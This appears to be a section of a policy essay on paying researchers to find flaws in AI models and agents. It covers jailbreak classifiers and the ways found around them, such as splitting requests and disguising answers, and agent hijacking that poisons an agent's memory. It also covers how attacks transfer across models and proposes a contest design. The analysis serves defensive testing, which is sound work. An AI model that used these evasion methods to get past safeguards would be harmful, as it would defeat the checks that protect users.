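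Scenarios in Gray Swan's recurring contests already include unintended financial transactions, data leaks, destroyed data and compromised systems, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI. A contest could put a monetary value on the transactions and use broad categories for the rest.

### Whether repairs last

Repairing an AI system often makes attacks harder without ending them. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Later testing found two broad ways around them, splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic then developed newer classifiers designed to stop both, but in June 2026 it said it suspected that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

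Models can be made much harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, the time needed to jailbreak a leading model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within about six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar 40-fold increase in expert effort for some kinds of request, but AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

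Attacks on agents have also come back after repairs. After OpenAI patched ShadowLeak, a way to steal data through a ChatGPT agent, Radware, the security firm that discovered it, described a successor in *ZombieAgent*. The newer attack could also alter an agent's memory, so that the agent stayed compromised in later sessions. Repairs can also be slow. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that the assistant Grok was still leaking user data through a flaw that a researcher had reported in June.

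Some flaws in AI agents can be patched like ordinary software bugs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a fault in how ChatGPT displayed previews of web content, which let attackers get around a restrictive security setting and steal chats. OpenAI patched it. The contest rules need hardly any changes to cover flaws like this one, which are in the software around the model.

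Repairs to ordinary code are not always reliable either. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and defend software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker still won 115 of them. In one of those wins, the original attack stopped working, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. Each round continued from the previous one, so a few bad repairs may account for many of the losses. Still, the results weaken the contrast between code that stays fixed and models that don't, at least when the attacker is persistent and can see the repair.

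Majumdar and Chavan work out what it would take for repeated testing to close every hole. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any attack that still works, and every repair works and lasts. An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. To be at least 1 − δ sure that none is left, the company needs at most about

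ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks, a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round and 95 percent confidence, that is about 990 rounds. If the 1,000 attacks belonged to 20 families that each needed only one repair, about 600 rounds would be enough, even if a family were no easier to find than a single attack.

Real systems break both assumptions. Further training can undo an earlier repair, so a company should rerun every attack it has paid for on each new version. New tools and longer conversations also keep making new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that, when this happens, a company may eventually block each particular attack yet always have some attack open. A finished contest therefore doesn't prove that an agent is safe, and the company should expect to pay for another after each major change.

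### Attacks that work on other companies' models

Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. Only 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but between 44 and 81 percent of those attacks worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus. Contestants could see what succeeded on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably makes attacks look somewhat more transferable than they are.

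*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports a similar pattern for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model when it works strongly on the first and when the two models represent text in similar ways. Training one model on another's answers to harmless questions made attacks carry over better. A model trained on the outputs of a rival company's model may therefore share some of its weaknesses.

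Some old attacks stop working on newer models. In the contest's sample, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That is still far too many for publishing the attacks to be safe.

Attacks that work on several models therefore make publication risky even after one company has fixed its own model, much as copied code does for blockchain projects. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the complete set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. This protected the closed models well but protected people who run Qwen less, and Qwen's developer can't update copies that others have downloaded.

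The same portability gives companies a good reason to share the cost of a contest, but a single prize pool would mostly pay for attacks on the weakest model. In the Gray Swan contest, about 1,670 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 60 against Claude Opus 4.5. If every success earned an equal share, researchers would earn 28 times as much in total for attacks on Gemini as for attacks on Opus, even though the attacks on Opus were much more likely to work on other models.

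Separate pots for each company would fix this. If each put in $75,000, a success against Opus would be worth $1,250 and a success against Gemini $45. Someone with an attack that worked on both would collect from both pots, so portable attacks would earn more without a special bonus. Companies that don't contribute would still benefit if the organisers sent them the findings. Contributors might resent that, but withholding an attack from a company whose users are exposed to it would be worse. Contributors would also get far more testing of their own products.

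### What else a finder could do

A bounty for flaws that let attackers hijack AI agents can probably be a smaller fraction of the possible loss than a bounty for smart contract flaws, at least while agents' spending limits are low. Someone who can steal from a contract may be able to take everything in one transaction. A thief using hijacked agents has to receive payments from many strangers, some of whom will complain, and the company can shut the feature down after the first few reports. The theft could still pay better than the bounty fairly quickly. If an attack works half the time and takes $100 from each victim, the thief would have about $7,500 after 150 agents have read the planted text, which is the reported maximum in OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents.

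Nobody can steal money directly with a jailbreak, but the finder may be able to sell it. A buyer has little reason to pay more than it would cost to find another. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000.

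OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a biology jailbreak exceeds the $14,000 minimum cost of finding one. The prize may still be too low, because the real cost could be much higher and a seller can sell the same jailbreak more than once. An honest researcher who had to spend $14,000 on the search would need at least a 28 percent chance of winning the prize to break even, compared with 56 percent under the earlier $25,000 prize.

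The more common alternative is presumably to post the jailbreak online for free. That brings immediate attention, whereas OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement. Attention clearly matters to finders, since participants in the Gray Swan contest made about 272,000 attempts for $40,000 in prizes, or $86 per participant. A company that forbids finders from discussing their work loses its cheapest way to reward them.

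The company could instead let researchers publish a general description of the method under their own names after a set delay, while keeping the prompts and answers secret. This would do little to win over someone who wants to hurt people or already has a buyer. But if honest researchers find the same attack, the company can block it, which makes the criminal's copy less valuable. The copy keeps more of its value if the repair doesn't also stop small variations, so weak repairs make bounties less useful against criminals too.

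### A design for an agent contest

The premises hold best for AI agents that can spend money, because a program can check the result and the losses can be measured in money. The design below is for a three-week contest with four companies and a total pot of $300,000. "Contest evidence" means audit contests have used the rule and their record supports it.

| Choice | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Each company supplies a test copy of one agent, with its tools and safeguards, and does not change it during the contest. Each simulated account holds $500. | Contest evidence for fixing the version, conjecture for the $500 |
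| Repeat trials | An attack must succeed in 10 of 28 runs, and then again in a second set of 28. A program checks whether money or private data left the account. | Contest evidence for requiring a working demonstration, conjecture for the numbers |
| Grouping | Two attacks are duplicates if one repair that the company has built makes both fail 59 times in a row, without the agent refusing many more harmless tasks. | Contest evidence for grouping by repair in code, conjecture for models |
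| Payout | Each company has its own $75,000 pot, with 30 percent guaranteed. Lost money or private data earns 10 points and other harm 3, with r = 0.85 and identity checks. | Contest evidence for the points, decay and partial guarantee, conjecture for separate pots |
| Sealed period | Companies see attacks on their own agents at once and rivals see nothing. General methods appear after 90 days, and exact prompts only when they fail on every agent in the contest. | Contest evidence for sealing reports, conjecture for the rest |
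| Filing fee | Each verified person gets two free reports, then pays a $50 deposit per report. The organisers refund it if the attack passes the trials. | Conjecture |

Companies would still repair their live products as soon as a serious attack arrived, and only the test copy would stay the same. Rivals learn much less from a change to a company's private safeguards than they did from the public repairs in the Fusaka contest.

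The grouping rule has the least evidence behind it and needs the most computing. After the deadline, each company would have 30 days to build its repairs, and an independent judge would run all the accepted attacks against them. With 100 accepted attacks and ten repairs, that takes up to 59,000 runs, less than a quarter of the number of attempts contestants made in the Gray Swan contest. If a company had no repair ready in time, the judge would group the remaining attacks by method.

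Suppose the judge has three findings against one company's agent. One researcher found a way to steal money, four others found a different way, and two found an attack that deletes calendar entries. The findings are worth 10, 6.14 and 2.55 points respectively, at about $4,013 per point. The sole finder gets $40,126, the four get $6,161 each and the two get $5,116 each. The payments would be the same if the seven researchers had submitted 200 rewordings of these attacks between them.

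The deposit can be small because a program does most of the checking. An attack that works a fifth of the time has about a 0.15 percent chance of passing both sets of trials. Even if passing would earn $6,161, filing the attack would earn only about $9 on average, less than the $50 deposit. A researcher whose attack works half the time would lose the deposit in 9 percent of cases, an average loss of less than $5.
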